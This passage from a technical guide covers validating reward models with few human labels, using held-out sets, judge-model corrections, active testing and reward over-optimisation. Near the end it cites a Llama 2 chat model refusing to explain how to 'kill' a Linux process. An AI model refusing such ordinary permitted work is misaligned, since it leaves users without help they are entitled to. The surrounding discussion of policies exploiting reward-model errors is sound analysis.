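3. Remove these prompts and their near-duplicates from the pool, so that the selection rule can't choose other pairs from them.
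4. Start active selection on the rest of the pool, and don't use the reserved labels to decide which pairs to label next.

If the developer waits until active learning has finished selecting pairs and then samples the validation set from what remains, the most uncertain pairs will be missing, and the measured accuracy will probably be too high. The few random labels that start the active learning loop can't serve as the validation set either, because the first model trains on them.

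Researchers take similar precautions in their experiments. Zhao and Jun split their data at random at the start of each run, and Zhou and Biyik tested on 3,000 separate pairs. But 3,000 is 50 times the number of labels Zhou and Biyik's models could request, and a developer has to pay for held-out labels from the same budget as training labels.

The table shows the effect of setting aside validation labels from budgets of 50, 200 and 1,000 labels. The intervals assume 70% accuracy and independent pairs. Independence is a reasonable assumption with one pair per prompt. The training loss comes from the invented learning curve used earlier. The last column shows how many random labels each actively chosen label must be worth to make up for the smaller training set.

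| Budget | Reserved labels | 95% interval, in points | Accuracy lost in training, in points | Break-even value of a chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | ±28 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 25 | ±18 | 4.2 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 50 | ±13 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±9 | 0.4 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 200 | ±6 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

A developer with 50 labels would probably do better to draw them all at random and cross-validate than to reserve some for validation, unless there is strong evidence that active selection works on very similar data. A reserve of 10 labels is too small to distinguish a good model from a useless one, and a reserve of 25 leaves only half the labels for training.

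With 200 labels, a developer can reasonably reserve 50, which is enough to choose between very different candidates. Whether active selection then helps overall is uncertain, since a chosen label has to be worth a third more than a random one to make up for the 50 held out. The trade-off is much better with 1,000 labels, where reserving 100 to 200 lowers accuracy by less than a point. The developer could split 200 reserved labels into 100 for choosing a model and 100 for a final test.

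### Two halves that label each other

Semi-supervised learning can also reduce the number of labels a reward model needs. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tried to learn rewards from a few labelled episodes and thousands of unlabelled ones. Depending on the task, a simulated robot arm had to put an object into a box, insert one, slide one or stack a banana. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of which they could use to learn the reward.

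They compared two kinds of label. A timestep label marks whether the task is complete at each moment in an episode, while an episode label records only that the robot succeeded at some point. The simulator supplied both, so the labels contained no human error.

| Task | Episodes with timestep labels | Episodes with episode labels | Validation episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 28 | 181 | 89 |
| Insertion | 16 | 199 | 101 |
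| Slide | 19 | 206 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 47 | 371 | 59 |

With episode labels, the difficulty is to work out when each success happened. Konyushkova and colleagues did this as follows.

1. Divide the successful and the unlabelled episodes at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Give every moment a rough label. In successful episodes, it is 0 up to a fixed time and 1 afterwards. In unlabelled episodes, it is always 0.
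3. Train one reward model on each half.
4. Use the model trained on A to relabel the episodes in B, and the model trained on B to relabel those in A.
5. Train new models on the new labels, and repeat.

If the fixed time is step 100 but the object reaches the box at step 150, the rough labels are wrong for 50 steps. A model trained on the other half has not memorised those mistakes. It may have learned from many other episodes that high rewards go with an object in the box, and so give these 50 steps a low score. A model that relabelled its own training episodes would tend to reproduce the rough labels.

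With timestep labels, they trained on the labelled episodes and treated every timestep in the unlabelled ones as a failure. That label is sometimes wrong, but most timesteps were failures.

They then used each learned reward to train a policy on the recordings. With both methods, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Copying the actions in the successful episodes, without any reward, reached only a third to two-thirds of that level. Training on timestep labels was much less reliable without the unlabelled episodes. When those episodes were included, having eight times as many labels made little difference. Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that timestep labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes, but help when there are only 20 to 50.

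### Validating a reward learned from guessed labels

The savings were smaller than they appear from these numbers, because model selection also needed labels. Konyushkova and colleagues drew validation episodes from the unlabelled ones, labelled them in detail, and used them to choose settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the fixed time in step 2. Across the four tasks, they used 325 validation episodes, almost three times the 110 training episodes with timestep labels.

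They first tried accuracy and recall, the share of true successes that the model finds. Neither worked, because successes were rare. An episode ended 20 steps after the robot completed the task, or after 400 steps if it never did. In a successful episode of 200 steps, a model that never predicts success is therefore right on 90% of steps, and in a failed episode it is right on every step. A model that always predicts success has perfect recall.

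Validation loss on the guessed labels was also biased, because these labels count every moment in an unlabelled episode as a failure. A model that correctly recognises a success there gets a higher loss.

They settled on three measures that pay more attention to the rare successes:

- precision, the share of predicted successes that are real
- the F-score, which combines precision and recall
- the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

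All three measures correlated with the performance of the resulting policies, and reward models with very high scores reliably produced good policies. But the scores did not identify the best reward model in advance, and on the insertion task some models with low scores still produced good policies. The published curves seem to show, for each method, the best policy among those picked by the three measures, which a developer couldn't identify without the true reward.

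Relabelling also made the choice of settings less important. After several rounds, even reward models with worse settings led to good policies. But the tolerance for errors in the learned reward depended on how the policy was trained. A second algorithm, D4PG, learned reasonable policies in two tasks from the true reward but failed completely with a learned reward.

The two halves can't validate each other, although the procedure resembles two-fold cross-validation. The first model trained on A uses no data from B, but it supplies the labels for the next model trained on B, so that next model depends on both halves. From then on, only episodes outside A and B can give an independent check.

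This work is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods kept its basic plan of learning a reward from some of the data and using it to label the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe two of them. UDS gives every unlabelled step a reward of zero, which works surprisingly well. PDS fits a reward model and lowers its predictions where they are uncertain, so that the policy doesn't favour states with overestimated rewards. SURE trains with PDS and also chooses which steps to label.

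### Weighting a noisy dataset with a trusted one

A developer may have a large preference dataset of uneven quality and a small one that they trust. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* weights each pair in the large dataset, and adjusts the weights so that the trained reward model does well on the trusted pairs.

A single training step shows how this works. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on noisy pair i, wᵢ its weight, and α the learning rate. The step changes the model's parameters from θ to

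θ′ = θ − α × (sum of wᵢ × gᵢ)

Let G be the gradient of the trusted loss at θ′. By the chain rule, the derivative of the trusted loss with respect to wᵢ is

−α × gᵢ · G

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the derivative is negative, so a larger weight on pair i would lower the trusted loss. If they point in opposite directions, a larger weight would raise the loss, so the weight should fall. A derivative like this, taken through the training process, is called a metagradient. The developer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the trusted loss, sets any negative weight to zero, and trains again.

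Earlier methods calculated metagradients only one step ahead. The new method calculates them over longer stretches, typically 5 to 10% of a training run. Very short stretches gave significantly worse results. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 155,577 pairs labelled by Arena's users and used two trusted datasets.

| Purpose | Expert prompts | Science, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
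| Setting the weights | 3,000 pairs | 6,796 pairs |
| Deciding when to stop | 100 pairs | 100 pairs |
| Final test | 547 pairs | 6,796 pairs |

On science, mathematics and code, the test loss was 0.578, 15% lower than for ordinary training with equal weights. This implies that ordinary training had a loss of about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.693 from giving every response the same score. TRAK did best among the methods that estimate how much each noisy pair contributes and keep only the best pairs, with a loss of 0.619.

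Weighting also made labels from a judge model more useful. With equal weights, adding 110,000 judge-labelled pairs to 45,000 human-labelled ones gave no improvement over the human labels alone. With learned weights, the combination did better than either source alone.

All seven researchers are affiliated with Arena or another company, Hiddenweights, and Arena provided the main training data. An independent replication, especially on data from another source, would make the results more convincing.

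### Are trusted labels better for weighting or for training?

The trusted pairs could also go straight into the training set. The researchers combined 33,000 of Arena's pairs with a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the 6,796 trusted pairs. They compared using the trusted pairs only for training, using them only for weighting, and splitting them, with 250 for weighting and the rest for training. The split gave the lowest test loss for all four amounts of trusted data.

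They present this as evidence that weighting outperforms fine-tuning on the trusted data, but the comparison seems to be with adding trusted pairs to ordinary training, not with a separate fine-tuning stage at the end. Their theoretical examples do cover such a stage. In certain linear regressions with more features than trusted examples, weighting removes the error entirely as the noisy dataset grows, while fine-tuning doesn't. But they constructed these examples to show that such cases exist.

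For a developer with few labels, the more useful result is that 250 trusted pairs were enough for weighting. But even the smallest budget left about 1,450 trusted pairs for training, so it is unclear whether weighting would be a good use of a developer's only 240 pairs. The developer could test weighting as one more candidate by using 180 pairs to weight a public dataset in one run and the same 180 to train directly in another, then comparing the results on the other 60. A comparison on 60 pairs would detect only a large difference.

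### Why the weighting set is training data

The trusted labels shape the model by determining the weights of the noisy pairs, so the trusted set isn't really a validation set, even though the model never trains on its pairs directly. The method adjusts 155,577 weights, one per noisy pair, to lower the loss on 6,796 trusted pairs. If some trusted labels are wrong, it can raise the weights of noisy pairs that contain the same mistakes.

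Cawley and Talbot found the same overfitting when they tuned a classifier's settings, but here there are vastly more settings. The researchers also tried a simpler rule that calculates each weight from the text of the pair, but its 4,609 parameters still outnumber the 3,000 trusted pairs in the expert set. The final loss on the trusted set is therefore a training loss, so they needed separate pairs for deciding when to stop training and for testing.

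Their stopping set had only 100 pairs, a realistic size for a small project. It was enough to produce good results here, but they also used the same pairs to help decide how much data the competing methods should discard. They left alternatives such as cross-validation to future work. Cross-validation for weighting would mean learning new weights for each fold, without the trusted pairs in that fold.

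The developer should also draw the trusted pairs at random from the conditions in which the system will be used. If the developer chose them actively, the weights would be higher for noisy pairs that help with close calls, at the expense of the clear cases that the system mostly handles.

### What to do with one more label

Suppose the developer has 180 training pairs and 60 validation pairs, and the expert offers to label one more pair. Under the earlier assumptions about the learning curve and related pairs, the extra label would have roughly these effects.

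| Use | Effect of one more label | Does it have to come from a random draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | Raises accuracy by 0.026 points | No |
| Weight other data | Unknown with so few labels | Yes |
| Choose between two candidates | Raises expected accuracy by 0.020 points if they differ by 10 points, or 0.003 if they differ by 3 | Yes |
| Estimate final accuracy | Lowers the standard error by 0.08 points, from 9.4 | Yes |

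If a developer only wants the best model and the candidates are very different, a label is slightly more useful for training than for choosing between them. If the candidates are similar, it is about eight times as useful for training. Using a label to estimate the model's performance doesn't improve the model, but may be the most valuable use if the developer still has to decide whether the model is good enough to use.

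The developer can also change a label's use later, but only in one direction. A test label can become a validation label, and a validation label can become a training label when the developer retrains the chosen model. The developer can no longer use a label to test the model once it has influenced that model through fitting or weighting. They should therefore keep a new random label in the test set until they decide how to use it.

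## Getting more from each validation label

Sixty random validation pairs give only a rough estimate of a reward model's accuracy, but a developer can often make the estimate more precise without taking labels away from training. The developer can add thousands of labels from a judge model, a language model that labels pairs cheaply but imperfectly in place of a person, and use the human labels to correct for the judge's errors. The developer can also choose which pairs the expert labels and adjust the accuracy estimate to account for that choice.

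### Why judge labels need correcting

Suppose a reward model agrees with the expert on 70% of pairs and a judge model agrees with the expert on 68%, the rate at which judge labels matched human labels in the Arena data described earlier. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the earlier formula for mistaken labels gives the reward model a measured accuracy of 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 57.2% against the judge's labels. Collecting more judge labels would not remove the gap between this figure and the true 70%.

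The ranking of candidates can be wrong too. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider several models that are right wherever the judge is right, and in some other cases as well. The judge is wrong in those other cases, so it marks the models' correct answers as mistakes. Better models have more of these answers, so the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order.

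A developer might try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long responses, without using human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps only if the human standard doesn't share the preference. The paper tested this on Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, which also rewards detail. Correcting for length there reduced the share of the true top two answers that the method found from 58% to 52%. Without human labels, the developer can't tell whether the human standard shares the preference.

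### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts it. For each pair, let s be 1 if the reward model agrees with the expert and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if it agrees with the judge and 0 otherwise. The judge labels a large set of N pairs, and both the judge and the expert label a separate small set of n pairs. The estimate is

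estimated accuracy = (average t on the large set) + (average of s − t on the small set)

For example, the reward model might agree with the judge on 57.2% of the large set. On the 60 validation pairs, it might agree with the expert on 42 and with the judge on 35. Adding the average difference of 7/60, or 11.7 percentage points, to 57.2% gives an estimate of 68.9%. The method is unbiased if both sets come from the same distribution, because the two averages of t then cancel in expectation and leave the average of s.

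The two sets are independent, so the variances of the two terms add up:

variance = Var(t)/N + Var(s − t)/n

The first term is almost zero with thousands of judge labels, but the second may be larger than Var(s)/n, the variance from human labels alone. In the example, s and t differ on 32% of pairs and their average difference is 0.128, so Var(s − t) is 0.32 − 0.128² = 0.304, compared with 0.21 for s. With 60 independent pairs, the correction therefore raises the standard error from 5.9 to 7.1 points.

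A weight, λ, fixes this by controlling how much the judge affects the result:

estimated accuracy = (average s on the small set) + λ × (average t on the large set − average t on the small set)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With unlimited judge labels, the variance is

(Var(s) − 2λ × Cov(s, t) + λ² × Var(t))/n

This is lowest when λ = Cov(s, t)/Var(t). Substituting this value gives

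lowest variance = Var(s) × (1 − ρ²)/n

where ρ is the correlation between s and t. Each human label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.7 gives 1/0.51 = 1.96, so 100 human labels are worth about 196. But in the example the correlation is only 0.33, so the best weight is 0.31 and the 60 labels are worth about 67. To reach a correlation of 0.7 with unrelated mistakes, the judge would have to agree with the expert on about 87% of pairs.

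A judge is usually less useful when its mistakes are correlated with the reward model's. If both prefer long responses, they agree on many pairs that both get wrong, so comparing them doesn't reveal those errors. The worst judge is probably the one whose labels the reward model trained on.

The developer also has to estimate λ from the human labels. For normally distributed scores, this increases the variance by a factor of about 1 + 1/(n − 3), or 2% with 50 independent labels. If the 60 pairs carry only as much information as 24 independent ones, the increase is about 5%, almost half of the 11% reduction from the judge in the example.

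### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased correction can more than double the value of human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They first showed that, for right-or-wrong scores and randomly chosen human labels, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than the one with the best weight. They then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human score at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

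A developer can easily check this condition for reward models by comparing how often the judge and the reward model each agree with the expert, because both do the same task. A judge at 68% and a reward model at 70% meet the condition. A stronger judge might not, particularly if the reward model has trained on only 180 pairs. For a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the reward model, with ε below 1, Dorner and colleagues give a limit of 2/ε for the prediction-powered estimate. For example, a judge at 80% makes two-thirds as many mistakes as a reward model at 70%, so the limit is 3.

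These limits are best cases. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the 80%-accurate judge multiplies the value of each human label by only 1.47. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert comparisons of chatbot responses, the factor was always below two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and was often far smaller. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of its final choice consistently raised the factor, to slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

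Mistakes in the human labels also limit how much a judge can help. If 20% of the expert's labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes, even a judge that is always right would disagree with a fifth of the labels. With that judge, 100 labels would be worth only about 147 labels without it.

### When the judge has to learn from the same labels

If a ready-made judge agrees poorly with the expert, the developer can fine-tune it, or fit a small model that predicts the expert's choice from the judge's probability and the response lengths. But a judge fitted to the 60 validation pairs will agree with the expert more often on those pairs than on new ones, so a correction estimated from them will be wrong. Using 30 pairs to fit the judge and the other 30 to estimate the correction avoids this problem but wastes labels.

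Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use folds instead.

1. Divide the human-labelled pairs into K folds and train K judges, each on all the folds except one.
2. Have every judge label the large set, and average t over all the pairs and judges.
3. Have each judge label the fold it didn't train on, and average s − t over all the human-labelled pairs.
4. Add the two averages.

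In symbols, with tⱼ for the score from judge j,

estimated accuracy = (average of tⱼ over the large set and all K judges) + (average of s − tⱼ over the small set, with j the judge that didn't train on the pair)

Each judge's average t has the same expected value on its held-out fold as on the large set, so the two cancel in expectation and the estimate is unbiased. Every human label helps both to train the judges and to correct the estimate. The reward model itself must not have been trained on any of these labels.

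Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction by estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest was lost between 2000 and 2015. They had satellite images of the whole region and reliable labels for between 319 and 957 parcels of land. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either using the labels alone or splitting them between training and correction, and its intervals varied less across random selections of labels. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) gets very similar intervals by resampling. *CollabEval* (2026) builds on cross-prediction to estimate the scores of several AI models and the differences between them.

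The theory behind the intervals is for large samples. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) assumes that the K fitted predictors become nearly identical as the number of labels grows. This is unlikely to hold for language models fine-tuned on 48 pairs each, but is more plausible for a small model with two or three parameters. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using all the labels to tune settings or preprocess the data, since either would leak information between folds. With six pairs per prompt, the developer should again keep all of a prompt's pairs in the same fold.

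### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Another approach is to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. The judge's sensitivity is the share of the reward model's correct choices with which it agrees, and its specificity is the share of the reward model's mistakes with which it disagrees. If a is the reward model's true accuracy, the average judge score is

average t = sensitivity × a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − a)

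Solving for a gives

a = (average t + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, both rates are 0.68, so the corrected accuracy is (0.572 + 0.68 − 1)/0.36 = 70%. But dividing by 0.36 also magnifies every error in the estimated rates almost threefold. The human labels are used only to measure the judge, and the formula doesn't directly use the reward model's accuracy on them.

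The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points, assuming that the reward model is right on 70% of pairs, its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the human-labelled pairs are independent, and judge labels are unlimited.

| Method | 50 human labels | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Judge at 68%, full prediction-powered correction | 7.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
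| Judge at 68%, best weight | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Judge at 68%, error rates | 18.3 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Judge at 87%, full prediction-powered correction | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Judge at 87%, best weight | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Judge at 87%, error rates | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

With the 68% judge, correcting by error rates is far worse than using no judge. The figure for 50 labels is optimistic, because only about 15 of those labels would measure specificity, and the standard error formula is unreliable when its denominator, here 0.36, is so uncertain. With the 87% judge, correcting by error rates does about as well as using no judge, while the best-weighted correction doubles the value of each label.

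In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derived the general condition for this method to beat human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true score is 50%, and higher when the score is further from 50%. None of the seven judges they measured on comparisons from Chatbot Arena met this condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of responses to instructions, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

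In simulations with 200 human labels and 1,000 judge labels, Lee and colleagues' corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals from uncorrected judge labels almost never did. In a test that used a tenth of the Chatbot Arena pairs for calibration, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, used the same error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. Near the threshold, their condition for beating human labels alone is the same as Lee and colleagues'. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, prediction-powered tests were usually better at recognising models that met the threshold. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates made all of these methods perform worse than a test that used the true rates. Feng and colleagues also warn that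 developers should choose the judge on separate data. Trying ten judge prompts on the 60 validation pairs and keeping the best would bias the correction.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's score and the judge's error rates together, so that the human labels inform both. It also restricts each error rate to the middle 75% of its plausible values, given the human labels, which adds some bias but lowers the variance. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative when the method also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels.

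Some evidence also comes from outside model evaluation. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning, another way to correct model labels with expert ones. On four datasets of short texts, both methods on average gave regression results closer to a reference than a small number of expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning was better overall but less consistent, so a developer can't count on it for any particular dataset.

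### Choosing which pairs to label

The previous section showed that actively chosen training labels make a biased validation set. Active testing avoids the bias by drawing pairs with known probabilities and weighting them accordingly. Suppose a pool has N pairs, and each of n draws selects pair i with probability πᵢ. The estimate is

estimated error rate = (1/n) × (sum of eᵢ/(N × πᵢ) over the selected pairs)

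where eᵢ is 1 if the reward model gets pair i wrong and 0 otherwise. The factors 1/(N × πᵢ) are importance weights, so the estimate is unbiased as long as no probability is zero.

The variance of the estimate is lowest when the probability of selecting a pair is proportional to the square root of its chance of being an error. For example, half of the pool might be easy pairs with a 5% error rate and half hard pairs with a 55% error rate. The best probabilities then select about three hard pairs for every easy one, and 100 labels give the same precision as about 147 random ones. But the developer has to guess which pairs are hard, perhaps from the judge's disagreements with the reward model. If the guesses were exactly backwards, the estimate would still be unbiased, but 100 labels would give the precision of only about 40 random ones. With 50 labels, it seems sensible to limit this risk by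 drawing half of the pairs uniformly, because no weight can then exceed two.

### Picking the better of two models

Choosing which pairs to label is much more effective for comparing reward models. If two candidates order a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so the expert's label can't affect the difference in their accuracy. The developer can find these pairs without any labels and ask the expert to label only the rest.

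As before, d is the share of pairs on which the candidates disagree, and δ is the difference between their true accuracies. Among n labelled disagreements, one candidate's wins minus the other's, divided by n, has an expected value of δ/d. Multiplying it by d gives an unbiased estimate of δ with a variance of (d² − δ²)/n, compared with (d − δ²)/n for random pairs. With 20% disagreement, the variance is about a fifth as large, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 340 labels instead of the 1,700 calculated earlier.

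The table shows how often the better candidate scores higher, assuming a 3-point difference, 20% disagreement and one pair per prompt.

| Human labels | Random pairs | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 86% |
| 100 | 75% | 94% |
| 200 | 83% | 98% |

To find 50 disagreements, the developer needs about 250 prompts with two responses each. This takes some computation but no extra time from the expert. The pairs must be a random sample of the disagreements in a pool that represents the conditions of use. Labels collected this way can't measure either candidate's accuracy, because they omit every pair on which the candidates agree. They also can't be reused for a fair comparison with a third candidate, which would disagree with the others on different pairs.

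The developer can save more labels by stopping early. Suppose the expert labels disagreements one at a time until one candidate has seven more wins than the other. With a 3-point difference, the better candidate wins 57.5% of disagreements. By the usual formula for a random walk between two limits, this rule picks the better candidate 89% of the time and takes 37 labels on average. With a 10-point difference, it almost always picks the better one, after about 14 labels. If the candidates are equally good, it takes about 49 labels on average, so the developer should also set a maximum. The measured lead will usually be too large, because the rule stops when one candidate is doing well.

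With several candidates, the developer can label pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and drop a candidate when it falls clearly behind. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested several rules for choosing the next comparison when the goal is to find the best few options, using a judge's verdicts rather than human labels. When the same pair could be judged repeatedly, the paper's own rule beat comparing all the options in turn, but did no better than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and LUCB. So using a good adaptive rule may matter more than which one the developer chooses.

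A judge adds little to this kind of comparison. When the two reward models win nearly equally often on the pairs where they disagree, the correlation between human and judge scores is about 2 × accuracy − 1, so a judge that is right on 68% of those pairs increases the value of each label by only 15%. The judge's accuracy on such pairs may well be lower, since they tend to be hard. Dorner and colleagues also note that choosing the best weight separately for each comparison can produce an inconsistent ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

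### Matching the labelled subset to the pool

Before relying on a judge, the developer needs to know how closely it agrees with the expert. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other judges to choose which items people should label to measure that agreement.

1. Have the judge and several other language models score every item in the pool.
2. Calculate the average correlation between the judge and the other models over the whole pool.
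3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows, and calculate the same average in each.
4. Have people label the subset whose average is closest to the pool's, and calculate the correlation between the judge and the human scores on it.

This approach assumes that a subset that is typical in how models agree with each other will also be typical in how the judge agrees with people. That assumption can fail if all the models make the same mistake on a group of items in the pool, because comparing the models with each other can't reveal it.

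Unell and colleagues tested the method on five judges and 15 sets of human ratings with 300 items each. Compared with random selection, it reduced the average error of the estimated correlation by 18.7% and needed about a third fewer labels for the same error. In one medical example, 25 labels chosen by the method gave the same error as 50 chosen at random. If each label takes five minutes and labelling costs $500 an hour, that would save $1,041.67.

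The tests of Metric Match covered budgets of only 5 to 50 labels, and its advantage over random selection shrank as the budget grew. With five labels, it beat random selection in 57 to 64% of single trials, depending on the measure of correlation. With 50 labels, it did so in 47 to 53%. Its average error was still lower in most settings, so it may mainly help by avoiding unusually bad subsets. There is little reason to expect much benefit at 100 or 200 labels.

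The method also estimates a correlation between ratings, not the accuracy of a reward model. A developer could adapt it by choosing a subset on which the reward model agrees with the judge about as often as it does in the pool. But the weighted prediction-powered estimate already corrects for a difference between these two agreement rates, and it has a formula for the standard error, which Unell and colleagues' method lacks.

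### When the human labels come from the wrong distribution

All these methods can give wrong estimates if the human-labelled pairs don't represent the conditions of use. Suppose the judge's labels make the reward model look 2 points too accurate on chat and 10 points too accurate on code. Use is half chat and half code, so the correction should be 6 points. But if 48 of the 60 human-labelled pairs are chat, as in a validation set that copies the labelled pool's mix, the measured correction is only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. The final estimate is then 2.4 points too high, and labelling more pairs with the judge would not reduce that error.

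If the developer knows the type of each pair, they can correct the chat and code estimates separately and then average them. The correction for code still depends on 12 human labels, so its standard error is large. Cross-prediction has the same weakness because all its folds come from the same 60 pairs.

Correcting by error rates is more robust in one respect. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the reward model's accuracy differs between the human-labelled pairs and the pairs in use, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 70%, and the reward model is right on 50% of the pairs in use but 75% of the easier, human-labelled pairs. The average judge score in use is 60%. On the human-labelled pairs, the judge and human averages are both 75%, so the full prediction-powered correction is zero and the estimate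 stays at 60%. With the best weight, the estimate is 66%, because that version relies more on the human scores. The error-rate formula gives the correct 50%, from (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1).

However, judges are likely to make more mistakes on close pairs, so the error rates often change. If active learning selected the human-labelled pairs, many will be close, and the error-rate correction will also be biased. Few developers with 50 to 200 labels could check whether the rates are stable, since each rate would depend on a few dozen labels or fewer for each type of pair.

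The judge, by contrast, can be tuned on data from a different distribution. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) transfers a predictor from one population to another and corrects it with human labels from the new one. A judge tuned on a large public preference dataset can therefore help evaluate a reward model for chat and code, as long as the labelled pairs used to correct it are a random sample from the reward model's actual use.

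## What a validation score says about the policy trained on the reward

The methods so far estimate how often a reward model agrees with the expert on a fixed set of pairs, but the developer usually wants to know how good a policy trained on the reward model's scores will be. A high validation score doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training moves the policy's outputs towards whatever the reward model overrates.

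### A flaw that accuracy hardly registers

Suppose 1% of the policy's responses contain an invented quotation, and the reward model scores these responses above all others while the expert always rejects them. About 2% of random pairs include exactly one such response, so a reward model that would otherwise be right on 70% of pairs loses only 1.4 points of accuracy. The ten held-out prompts in the running example have 40 responses, and there is a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that none of them has the flaw.

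Suppose the developer uses best-of-n selection, which generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The system will output an invented quotation whenever at least one of the n responses contains one. This happens 15% of the time with 16 responses, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further, because it also makes the policy write such responses more often.

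*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, during training, the reward model scores only the training prompts and the current policy's own outputs. Accuracy on other prompts and outputs may therefore be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy treats every error as harmful, although errors affect training in different ways. For example, ranking two poor responses in the wrong order may do little damage if a good one outscores both.

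### Objective mismatch and over-optimisation

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called this problem objective mismatch. They took the term from model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. The most accurate predictor doesn't always produce the best plans.

Lambert and Calandra argued that developers assume, without evidence, that progress on each of three measures carries over to the next: the reward model's agreement with human labels, the score it gives the policy, and the policy's results on benchmarks or with users. They put the highest held-out accuracy of typical reward models at 60 to 75%, which leaves a lot of disagreement for a policy to exploit. As an example of a failure, they cited a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Their paper argues the point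 without testing it experimentally, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch between these measures usually is.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, which let them track the true reward throughout training. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs. As the distance grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

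If d is the square root of the KL divergence, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

gain in gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and its amount of training data. The slope is α − β × ln d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the gold reward peaks there. The whole gain has disappeared at d = e^(α/β), which is 2.72 times as far, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

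Validation pairs usually come from the starting policy or one like it, where d is close to zero. They can show whether the true reward is likely to rise at first, but they reveal much less about where it will peak. The developer also can't calculate the peak from the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but found no clean law for its effect. The exact formula may not matter much, since the 2024 paper found that a quadratic curve in d fitted its own data about equally well.

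### Four ways to score a reward model

The usual validation metrics are pair accuracy and log loss, which is the average of the loss defined at the start. A developer with several responses per prompt can also calculate the within-prompt correlation between the model's scores and the expert's ratings, or the expert's average rating of the model's highest-scored response to each prompt. The latter simulates best-of-n selection.

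Suppose an expert rates four responses to a prompt 9, 6, 5 and 2. One reward model scores them 2, 3, 1 and 0, which reverses the order of the best two. Another scores them 3, 2, 0 and 1, which reverses the order of the worst two.

| Metric | Best two reversed | Worst two reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Log loss | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Expert's rating of the top-scored response | 6 | 9 |

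Only the last metric separates the two models, and it is the one that matters if the developer will use the reward model for best-of-n selection. But it uses only one response per prompt, so ten validation prompts give ten numbers. Pair accuracy uses all 60 pairs, so it will usually be less noisy.

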